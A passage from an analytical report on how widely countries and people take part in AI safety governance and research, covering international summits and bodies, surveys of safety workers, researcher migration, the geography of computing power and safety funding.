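Later summits drew far more signatories. About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement in February 2025, and 92 signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, according to Sengupta's *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (2026), a review for the Global Network Initiative and National Law University Delhi. The topics also changed. Sengupta describes Bletchley as a summit on "frontier AI" and existential risks. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, Paris was about AI in the general interest, and New Delhi's theme was "People, Planet, and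 Progress".

The summits gained signatories as they moved away from their original topic, and a general declaration about shared benefits is easier to sign than a specific one about catastrophic risk. The rise from 28 to 92 signatories therefore probably overstates how much participation in safety governance has widened.

The summits' drift towards development and access seems to show some Indian influence. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, and a host has a large say over the agenda. But the drift began before India's turn as host, so India was not solely responsible for it. The drift also lost some support, at least in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

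### Safety institutes and expert panels

AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test AI models and research their risks. Sengupta lists ten members of their international network: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In December 2025 the members renamed it the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

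This is the narrowest of the bodies that deal directly with safety. Membership is probably most useful to governments that want technical knowledge, because members share test methods and results. Wealth alone doesn't explain who belongs. Sengupta's list of members includes Kenya but not India, which is much richer and announced a safety institute in January 2025. Sengupta calls Kenya's membership significant symbolic progress, but notes that Kenya has far less capacity than the other members and that people worry whether shared tests will suit its languages and conditions.

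The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Bletchley governments commissioned, has an advisory panel with a wider membership. Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to the panel for the first full edition, in January 2025. The 30 countries are the Bletchley signatories plus Mexico and New Zealand, so a country that Britain did not invite in 2023 had little chance of a seat. The panel advises on drafts, but the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a separate group of writers decide the content.

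The same division between advisers and writers appears in Chinese-led work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a UN-centred system and includes a chapter on inclusiveness. About three-quarters of the contributing organisations are Chinese, as are all of those in the writing group, although one of the two leads is at Cambridge and the contributors include people from a Brazilian university, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and an Arab technology organisation. Few reports list writers separately from contributors, and without such lists both of these reports would seem more international than they are.

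### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies meant to include all countries, both of which the Advisory Body had recommended. All member states endorsed the resolution that created them, according to UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which gave a Latin American country a rare lead role in drafting.

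The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Candidates applied through an open call, the Secretary-General chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed the list as a whole. The resolution that created the panel allows at most two members of any one nationality and requires two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

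The nationality limit guarantees that the panel's members come from at least 20 countries, and it holds the United States and China to 5% of the seats each. By the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, US authors contribute to 21% of AI safety articles and Chinese authors to 12%. People who think seats should follow expertise will see the limit as a distortion, while those who think every country has a claim to be heard will see it as the purpose of a UN panel. The rule for co-chairs is less strict than it sounds, because the UN's trade body classes Singapore and Qatar as developing.

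In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and two states abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Some may have had no one available who followed the subject, but states miss Assembly votes for many reasons, including indifference and a wish to avoid offending the United States.

The panel finished a preliminary report in time for July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the problems it identified include the lack of good ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents and reduce bias, the spread of sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, and the environmental harm from AI infrastructure. This agenda is broader than Bletchley's, but it only partly matches the subjects the Advisory Body found missing from the major initiatives in 2024, which included discrimination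 but also access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in war.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to every member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The Advisory Body had asked for two meetings a year. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

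Its main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House singles out a suggestion from Costa Rica that groups of countries should reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reporting, and methods for evaluating AI in several languages.

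Interoperability was a central theme of the co-chairs' summary, but it would probably have appeared there without Costa Rica's suggestion, because it was already among the purposes of the Dialogue when the Assembly created it. A better test of influence from outside the usual group is whether governments later adopt the 2027 deadline and the multilingual evaluations. Costa Rica is also not typical of the countries missing from the 2024 count, since the World Bank moved it into the high-income class in 2025.

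The Dialogue has universal membership but little power. Chatham House thinks it cannot bind the United States or China and will be most useful to other countries that want compatible rules. Compatible rules would still help a small country's AI developers, who could show compliance once instead of paying for separate certification in each market.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier without winning formal approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The article lists 28 founders: ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The 29th is presumably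 China.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the official total was 38, and China had become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

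Of the 37 signatories on these lists, 13 are African, 16 Asian, four European and four Latin American or Caribbean. WAICO's 13 African members are more than double the six African states that were party to any of the initiatives in the UN's 2024 count. Of the 24 members named in public announcements, only Russia and Brunei were on the World Bank's list of high-income countries for the year to June 2026. *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, notes that the United States, India and the members of the European Union have not joined.

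Many others attended but did not sign. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

WAICO appears to have little power. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance. Another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), gives the fullest account of its work. The first priority is helping developing countries build capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and the third is supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Members remain free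 to work with anyone else, and joining is not supposed to place "unnecessary" constraints on their own AI development.

It is hard to say how much influence the African members have gained. Sun and Zhou mention sovereign equality among the members' principles and decision procedures among the contents of the agreement, but they don't explain how those procedures work. China proposed the organisation, hosts it in Shanghai and is the most likely supplier of most of the technology, so a country could have an equal vote and still have little say over what it is offered.

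Thirteen African governments joined WAICO within about two weeks, so a general lack of interest in international AI bodies can't explain their absence from the earlier ones. Perhaps nobody had invited them, or perhaps they care more about the training and technology WAICO promises than about the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley. Kerry, who wrote two years before WAICO existed, thought that the benefits of AI mattered more to many UN members than the safety and ethics questions that dominate policy debates. Both explanations could be true. Membership lists can't separate them, but an open invitation to a body devoted to frontier safety would, by showing whether these governments join when asked.

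Some countries can choose more than one side, though few poor countries have as much to bargain with as Kazakhstan. It signed the WAICO agreement and also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates the AI hardware supply chain (*Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). In June 2026 it agreed with an American firm on a computing project that would use Nvidia chips and be worth up to $10 billion. A month later it signed contracts worth more than $15 billion with Chinese partners.

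### Using a seat, and the 2027 review

In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the United Nations University considers the position of countries with less to offer. Schoemaker observes that WAICO, Pax Silica, the OECD and the safety institute network all decide their own membership, so a country outside them has no standing and can only wait to join on terms that others have set. As a UN employee, Schoemaker has an obvious reason to prefer UN bodies, but the point about membership is still true.

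Schoemaker also says that a seat at the UN may go unused. Some delegations have nobody who can follow a technical negotiation, some ministries lack the staff to work out a position, and some governments have no budget to send anyone. Counting the technical specialists in each delegation to Geneva would show how common this is, and would measure participation much better than counting the countries invited. Chatham House suggests holding the Dialogue alongside the UN's other technology meetings in Geneva. This would reduce the resources the Dialogue needs but, without safeguards, might also give more influence to the companies that attend those meetings.

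The next decision on who gets a say is likely to come in 2027, when UN members review the Global Digital Compact, the digital cooperation framework they adopted by consensus in 2024. Two or more co-facilitators appointed by the President of the General Assembly will run the review and have a large part in setting its scope. It could be limited to checking progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or widened to examine the summits, the institute network, WAICO and the rest against common expectations. A wider review would let every UN member comment, including those that belong to none of these groups. Schoemaker favours this option but argues that it will achieve little unless someone also pays for poorer countries to prepare and attend.

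## What surveys show about people working on AI safety

Engineers, policy staff, grant-makers and organisers do much of the work on AI safety, but publication counts miss those who write no papers, and membership lists count governments rather than individuals. No census covers these people, so the closest evidence comes from voluntary surveys, lists of organisations and training programme records.

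### The effective altruism survey

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them concluded that catastrophe from advanced AI was one of the most important problems, and many of AI safety's early staff and funders came from the movement.

The survey of the effective altruism community can partly substitute for data on the AI safety field, but the two populations differ. Only 28.7% of respondents in 2024 gave full-time work on an important cause as their main way of doing good, and AI is one of several such causes. Many AI safety researchers also have no connection with effective altruism.

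The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the survey, and 2,078 people took part in 2024. The table takes the share of respondents living in each area from Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* and divides it by that area's approximate share of world population.

| Residence | Share of respondents | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 4.2% | 8 |
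| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 0.9% | 16 |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 8% | 4 |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 87% | 0.2 |
| All LMICs (overlaps with the rows above) | about 7% | 83% | 0.08 |

The "rest of the world" row makes the survey look more global than it is, because Canada and Australia account for 8.7 of its 20 percentage points. The figure for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) comes from the comments under the post, where Elsey and Moss add that about half of these respondents live in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Roughly 145 respondents live in LMICs, about 70 of them in those four countries. The four have nearly 40% of the world's population, so they are no better represented per person than the other LMICs.

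The American and British shares fell in earlier surveys, but the decline may have slowed or stopped since 2022. Trends are hard to judge because about 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022.

### Alignment researchers and headcounts

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran a smaller survey of people who work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It ran a separate survey of effective altruists alongside it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 375 respondents across the two surveys. About 125 of them were alignment researchers, according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024).

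AE Studio recruited nearly all of the 125 respondents through a post on LessWrong, an English-language forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible response, and the money went to AI safety organisations. This incentive works best on people who already value those organisations. Most respondents were under 30. Berg and colleagues highlight demographic results on gender, age, politics and experience, but not country. Respondents named about two dozen employers and programmes, and all those with a fixed address seem to be in high-income countries. This could be because the field has few members elsewhere or because the survey recruited through LessWrong.

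Estimates based on lists of organisations don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Someone in the field estimated from organisations' websites that about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations by September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was about 400.

The 2025 list doesn't give countries, but the country is easy to identify for most of its 115 entries. The only ones based in an LMIC appear to be five Chinese groups, which have 45 staff in total, or 4% of all staff on the list. None seem to be based in India, Brazil or Africa.

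The 4% is probably too low. The compiler searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers and often the fraction of staff who worked on safety. Readers objected that this leaves out university researchers who don't use the label "AI safety", and one suggested Chinese research institutes as the first place to look for omissions. Groups that English-speaking safety researchers haven't heard of are more likely to be in Chengdu or Bangalore than in Berkeley. The compiler also assigned people to the country of their employer's head office, so an Indian researcher working remotely for a London nonprofit would count as British.

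In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gave a higher estimate of two to three thousand people working full-time on making AI go well. The field has grown since 2025, but "making AI go well" may also cover more kinds of work.

### Which way the errors push

Language probably lowers the LMIC share. Most writing on effective altruism is in English, as Elsey and Moss point out, so a researcher in Shanghai or São Paulo is less likely to come across the survey than one in Boston. As with the publication counts, this matters less for countries where universities teach in English.

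Labels have a similar effect. Someone who studies election manipulation in Nigeria or unreliable medical AI in India may be working on AI safety, broadly defined. But they may not consider themselves an alignment researcher, let alone an effective altruist, so neither survey is likely to reach them.

Local organising has the opposite effect, because nearly everyone in a small, new community may belong to one group whose leader urges them all to respond. Only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belong to a local group, compared with 40–80% in many other countries. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, supplies 1.9% of all respondents, according to a reader's comment under the post. That is more than a quarter of the number from all LMICs combined. An energetic organiser in an LMIC could similarly raise that country's share of respondents.

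Rethink Priorities also suspects that less committed members are less likely to answer the survey. If so, the survey overstates the British share, since 41% of British respondents describe themselves as highly engaged, compared with 24% of American ones. Outside Europe and the United States, 25% do, so this error probably has little effect on the comparison between Americans and people in LMICs.

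A short calculation shows how large the errors would have to be to matter. Suppose members of the movement in high-income countries are *k* times as likely to answer as members in LMICs. Then

true LMIC share = 7*k* ÷ (7*k* + 93)

If *k* is 3, the LMIC share rises from 7% to 18% and the representation ratio rises to about 0.2. For representation to be proportional, *k* would have to be about 65. No plausible difference in response rates is that large, so the shortage of LMIC members in effective altruism is real even though the 7% figure is rough.

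This corrects only for members who didn't answer, not for people outside the movement who do similar work. There may be many such people in China. Chinese-affiliated authors appear on 12% of AI safety articles, but China and three other countries together make up only about 3.5% of survey respondents, half of the LMIC total, so China's own share can be at most that. The survey is a poor guide to Chinese safety research, but a somewhat better guide to the network of nonprofits, funders and fellowships that grew up around effective altruism.

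### Gender and ethnicity

Men made up 68.8% of respondents to the effective altruism survey and women 26.3%. The imbalance was greater among alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues report in one place that 84% were men and in another that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both figures can be right only if about 7% of respondents were neither men nor women.

Recruiting from more countries would not necessarily reduce the gender imbalance. In data that Stanford HAI published on AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, men make up 72% in both India and the United States, 80% in Brazil, and 68% in Saudi Arabia, the lowest share. Alignment researchers were 84% male, a higher share than among AI authors and inventors in any of these countries.

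In the effective altruism survey, 75% of respondents identified as white, 10.3% as Asian and 4.9% as belonging to two or more groups. Elsey and Moss caution that the default ethnic categories are mainly American and may not suit other places. The categories also don't show which country respondents come from. A white Brazilian and a white Texan would give the same answer, and so might a software engineer in Hyderabad and a Californian whose parents came from India.

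Ethnicity is a bad proxy for where someone lives. About 25% of respondents did not identify as white, but only about 7% live in low- and middle-income countries. Even if none of that 7% were white, more than two-thirds of the non-white respondents would live in high-income countries. An organisation could become much more ethnically diverse without hiring anyone from a poorer country.

### Residence, origin and emigration

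A person's country of residence, like the affiliation on a paper, doesn't show where they come from. Among respondents to the effective altruism survey who live in the United Kingdom, 34.1% came from another country, compared with 12.4% in the United States. Much of this movement is between rich countries. Switzerland has the highest proportion of respondents from abroad, at 62%, most of them from Germany, followed by France.

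Migration could explain only part of the low LMIC share in the survey. Immigrants make up about a third of respondents in Canada and the Netherlands. Immigrants in those two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom together make up about 12% of the whole sample. Even if all of them came from LMICs, which is certainly false, the LMIC share by origin would be about 19% and the representation ratio only 0.23.

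Migration matters far more in AI research as a whole. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits a sample that the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, drew from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The sample covers 675 researchers who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers, and uses the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% of the sample, but only 11% of the sample worked at institutions in China. China's representation ratio was therefore about 1.6 by origin and 0.6 by workplace.

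India's case is more extreme. American institutions employed or taught 59% of the sampled authors, and 11% of those had first degrees from India, so Indian graduates in the United States made up about 6% of the sample. A year later, lower-middle-income countries, including India, accounted for 1.2% of NeurIPS papers, counted by where the authors worked. The two counts use different methods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that India had educated several times as many NeurIPS authors at American institutions as it employed at home. This could be due to better jobs, doctoral programmes and equipment abroad, but not to a lack of able people.

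Researchers who emigrate tend to stay abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. These researchers had already settled in the United States, and newer Chinese graduates seem to behave differently. By NeurIPS 2022, Chinese institutions' share of authors had risen to 28%, and a larger proportion of Chinese-origin researchers were staying in China. By contrast, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which covers 2022, reports a relative decline in India's share of top researchers by origin.

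More recent data suggest that the outflow has slowed. Stanford HAI puts India's net flow of AI authors and inventors in 2025 at −16.9, Brazil's at −3.6 and the United States' at +26.0, down from a peak of +324.6 in 2022. These figures are twelve-month averages, probably in people per month. If so, India lost about 200 people over the year, or 0.4% of its 50,460 authors and inventors, and Brazil lost the same percentage. Departures at that rate would take decades to severely deplete a research community, so the present imbalance is due more to people who left earlier.

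A larger dataset seems to show the opposite. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses online professional profiles of 1.6 million AI workers. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of AI workers with Indian degrees rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in the United States and from 28.2% to 33.4% in the United Arab Emirates. But these profiles include many software and data professionals who would not count as authors or inventors. The Indian share can also rise without anyone leaving India, and some of the American increase may come from the fall in the Chinese-trained share, from 10.6% to 7.7%.

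Using first degrees as a proxy for origin probably understates emigration a little, because a Ghanaian who goes to university in London at eighteen counts as British. Interface notes that only about 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, come from abroad, though the figure is 18% in the United Kingdom. A bigger limitation is that India and Brazil are the only LMICs in Stanford HAI's migration charts, so the charts can't show how many researchers African countries lose. None of these datasets separates safety researchers from other AI researchers.

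### Applicants to training programmes

Many people now enter the field through courses and fellowships, whose organisers know who applied and who got in. BlueDot Impact trained 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and gives a figure of over 10,000 for 2026. These totals aren't broken down by country. Most of BlueDot's 20 staff are in San Francisco and London.

MATS is a much more selective research fellowship that pairs about 120 people with mentors in each round. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 to 2,210 over five rounds, though not steadily. Its companion analysis, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, compares applicants by gender and race but not by country.

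Over the last four MATS rounds, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants met the mentors' standard. Women were 24% of applicants who gave their gender in the first of these rounds and 31% in the latest, in summer 2026, so the shortage of women at MATS arises mostly before anyone reads an application. The same two figures for India or Nigeria would show whether few people apply from there or whether mentors turn them down. None of the surveys can show this.

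Nationality is no formal barrier, since MATS's *Winter 2026* invites applications from US and non-US citizens alike. But the selection process may favour people who are already close to the field. In the summer 2026 round, MATS scored applicants to its main track as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

It then multiplied the research part by 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Someone with otherwise full marks but only distant experience would score 0.80 instead of 1.00.

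References may also put applicants from outside wealthy countries at a disadvantage. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. Having one was only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. A graduate in Nairobi will usually find such a reference harder to get than an equally able graduate in Berkeley.

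Short fellowships can reasonably look for relevant experience. Still, in three earlier rounds, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Mentors rate only admitted applicants, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Even so, a middling application score is weak evidence that someone would have done badly.

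## Records of computing power, safety funding and travel

To do AI safety research, people need a model to study, money to live on and, usually, some time in person with others in the field. All three are easier to get in a rich country. The figures for computing power are the most unequal, but a lack of computing power probably isn't what keeps most people out.

### Where the AI chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of AI chips that anyone can rent. In October 2023 they searched the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres whose location the customer chooses. For each region they recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips it offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of these, 101 regions in 30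 countries had AI chips.

They call countries with chips good enough to train AI models the "Compute North", and countries whose older chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". The rest, which is most of the world, is the "Compute Desert". The table below regroups their counts by the World Bank's income classes for the year to June 2026.

| Countries | Regions with any AI chips | Regions with the A100 (launched 2020) | Regions with the H100 (launched 2023) |
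|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 59 | 38 | 9 |
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| All other LMICs | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The one A100 region in the bottom row is in India. Africa had one region with AI chips, in South Africa, and it offered only a chip model from 2017.

The Oxford group repeated its census in 2025 with nine companies. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was still the only African country on the list. Brazil was the only South American one, although the 2023 census had also found old chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the cloud companies had withdrawn those chips or the researchers no longer counted them.

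These censuses record which chips a region offers but not how many. They also leave out private clusters, and the 2023 one left out the chips Google designs for itself. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, which would make the real gap wider than the censuses show.

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI computing power is located. It finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, with nearly four-fifths of the world's people, have about 18%. The representation ratios (share of computing power divided by share of world population) are about 17 for the United States, 0.6 for China and 0.2 for the rest.

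Ownership is also very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the smuggled chips is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9%.

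Even China's biggest AI data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one of them, in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and $6.4 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that its capacity was about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These figures are weak evidence of who can do safety research. The 2023 counts place Switzerland in the Compute South, yet Swiss researchers are not known to lack computers. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that people can use cloud computing remotely, so a researcher in Nairobi can rent a chip in Virginia. Living near a giant data centre also helps little, because companies own most of these centres. A professor in Tennessee, for example, has no more right to use Colossus 2 than one in Dhaka. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found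 that the share of capacity belonging to governments and universities had shrunk as companies built their own machines.

Safety research isn't distributed like computing power either. The United States has 72% of the recent computing power, but US authors appear on 21% of the safety articles counted by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

Location matters more for governance. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can most easily enforce its rules on AI developers when the chips they use are in its territory, for example by checking for compliance before a model is trained there. A government in the Compute Desert lacks this means of enforcement, even if it signs declarations.

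### Which safety research needs large machines

Projects supported by the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), vary widely in how much computing power they need. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the fund's first grants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, which is largely theoretical work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a more predictable way to train models and want to test it "at meaningful scale", which takes a lot of hardware. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is developing a new kind of AI system.

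Much safety research falls between theory and training large models. Researchers can test a released model for dangerous or biased behaviour through its developer's paid interface, without owning chips. The AI Safety Fund, which the leading American developers set up with philanthropists, has paid for work that could probably be done this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how punishment shapes the behaviour of groups of AI agents.

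Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, needs access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training. Public interfaces don't provide these, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some good open-weight models are now fairly small. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At two bytes for each of its 32 billion parameters, it takes up about 64 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100 GPU. Training it further would take several times as much memory.

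Almost no one outside a few institutions can study how dangerous behaviour develops while a very large model is being trained, or test models before release, which requires the developer's permission. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises "priority access to top models" as a benefit of working at the institute. Money can't buy that access, so this barrier fits the explanation based on closeness to frontier developers better than the one based on resources. Most researchers in Boston and Berlin lack this access too.

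### The price of a modest experiment

*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, cited earlier for its remarks on conference travel, is a good example of safety-related research on a small budget. It tested whether an open image model, Stable Diffusion, shows people from poorer countries in stereotyped costume whatever they are doing. The study combined 16 countries with eight activities, such as cooking or playing golf, and generated 25 images for each combination. Software then scored how similar each image was to a plain picture of a person from that country. For the 13 countries of the South, the clothes hardly changed with the activity (Egyptians, for instance, wore pharaonic headcloths on aeroplanes), and the average score was 0.74, compared with 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia.

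The main experiment needs 16 × 8 × 25 = 3,200 images. Twenty-five baseline images for each country and each activity would add 600. If each image takes ten seconds on a mid-range chip that rents for $1 an hour, all 3,800 would take about 10.6 hours and cost about $11. Ten times as much computing, to allow for failed first attempts, would cost $106.

The table also includes three months of one person's time, valued at the average national income per person. That income is $4,635 a year in the lower-middle-income country, which is at the very top of its income class, and roughly $85,000 in the United States.

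| | Lower-middle-income country | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $106 | $106 |
| Three months' pay | $1,159 | $21,250 |
| Total | $1,265 | $21,356 |
| Computing as a share of the total | 8% | 0.5% |

Researchers usually earn more than the national average, especially in poor countries, so 8% is probably too high. Computing takes a far larger share of the budget in the poorer country, but the whole project costs about a seventeenth as much there. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, also makes "rapid grants", which average just under $3,000 based on the totals in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). One of these grants would pay for the experiment twice in the poorer country and cover about a seventh of it in the richer one.

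A larger experiment using eight H100s for two weeks costs about $8,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. This equals five weeks of average income in the United States and 21 months of average income in the lower-middle-income country. At some point between the costs of the two experiments, computing goes from being an inconvenience to being expensive enough to deter people from starting.

Some public schemes offset the cost of computing, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists the vouchers in India's national AI programme among them. Free computing for safety research can also go to places where researchers already have plenty. In October 2026, Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents.

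### Who pays for safety research

Manifund, a platform where people publicly propose and fund projects, keeps a running list of the main AI safety funders. In November 2026 the list profiled thirteen, all of which seem to be based in the United States or Europe. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and were expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because several funders publish little and some of the money passes through two of them. The 2026 total is less than a third of what the Horinger data centre cost.

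Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the list's total for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to be the next largest funder in 2026.

How these funders find grantees probably matters more to an outsider than the size of their budgets. The table groups the funders by whether they were accepting applications at the start of November 2026.

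| How an outsider could get in | Funders | Expected giving in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General applications | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $142 million | 8% |
| Some open calls, but staff find most grants themselves | Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54% |
| No open call | OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, Astralis Foundation, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences | $710 million | 38% |

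Funders that take general applications expect to give away 8% of the money. Coefficient's $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in 2026 is more than these six funders together expect to give that year. Macroscopic lets people send proposals but doesn't reply to most of them. Schmidt Sciences held three open calls earlier in 2026, so the bottom row would have been somewhat smaller in spring.

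Some funders also restrict applicants by location. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has a $5 million safety fund that pays for conference trips, among other things, but only for people based in the United States or the United Kingdom. AI Forge, a US government programme, invites abstracts from American universities. The Foresight Institute strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has added a community site in Cape Town. But GTR, in Berlin, has no geographic focus. Astralis supports AI safety work in Asia, including China, but doesn't take unsolicited requests.

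Even when anyone may apply for funding, the payment terms can favour established institutions. The Alignment Project accepts applications from anywhere in the world but pays grants monthly in arrears, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. If the smallest grant, £50,000, ran for a year, the recipient would have to spend over £4,000 each month before being reimbursed. A British university could easily cover that, but a new group in Kampala might not be able to.

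### Grants by country

Neither Open Philanthropy's grants database nor Trace provides a breakdown by recipient country, so neither directly shows what share of this money reaches LMICs. Open Philanthropy's database lists each grant's recipient organisation, subject, amount and date. Trace, which Manifund compiled from about two dozen sources, covers $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. AI generated most of its subject tags, and some of its larger entries are guesses at a funder's total rather than individual grants.

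Someone could add the countries by hand, since Trace is free to download. Coefficient's two relevant funds list only 232 grants for 2025, so labelling those alone would cover most of that year's money. The main difficulty would be that an organisation's staff often live somewhere other than its legal address. An American charity may pay a researcher in Manila, and an Indian group may receive its grants through a sponsor in California.

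The Alignment Project is the best substitute because it ran a large open call. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of all applications. The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

With 60 grants, some fall from the 42 countries that applied to the eight that were funded is inevitable. Suppose the eight sent nearly all the applications and the other 34 sent one each. A lottery with the same success rate would fund two or three of the 34 on average, and would fund none about 7% of the time. If the 34 had sent six applications each, about a quarter of the total, a lottery would fund about a dozen of them, and the chance of funding none would be negligible.

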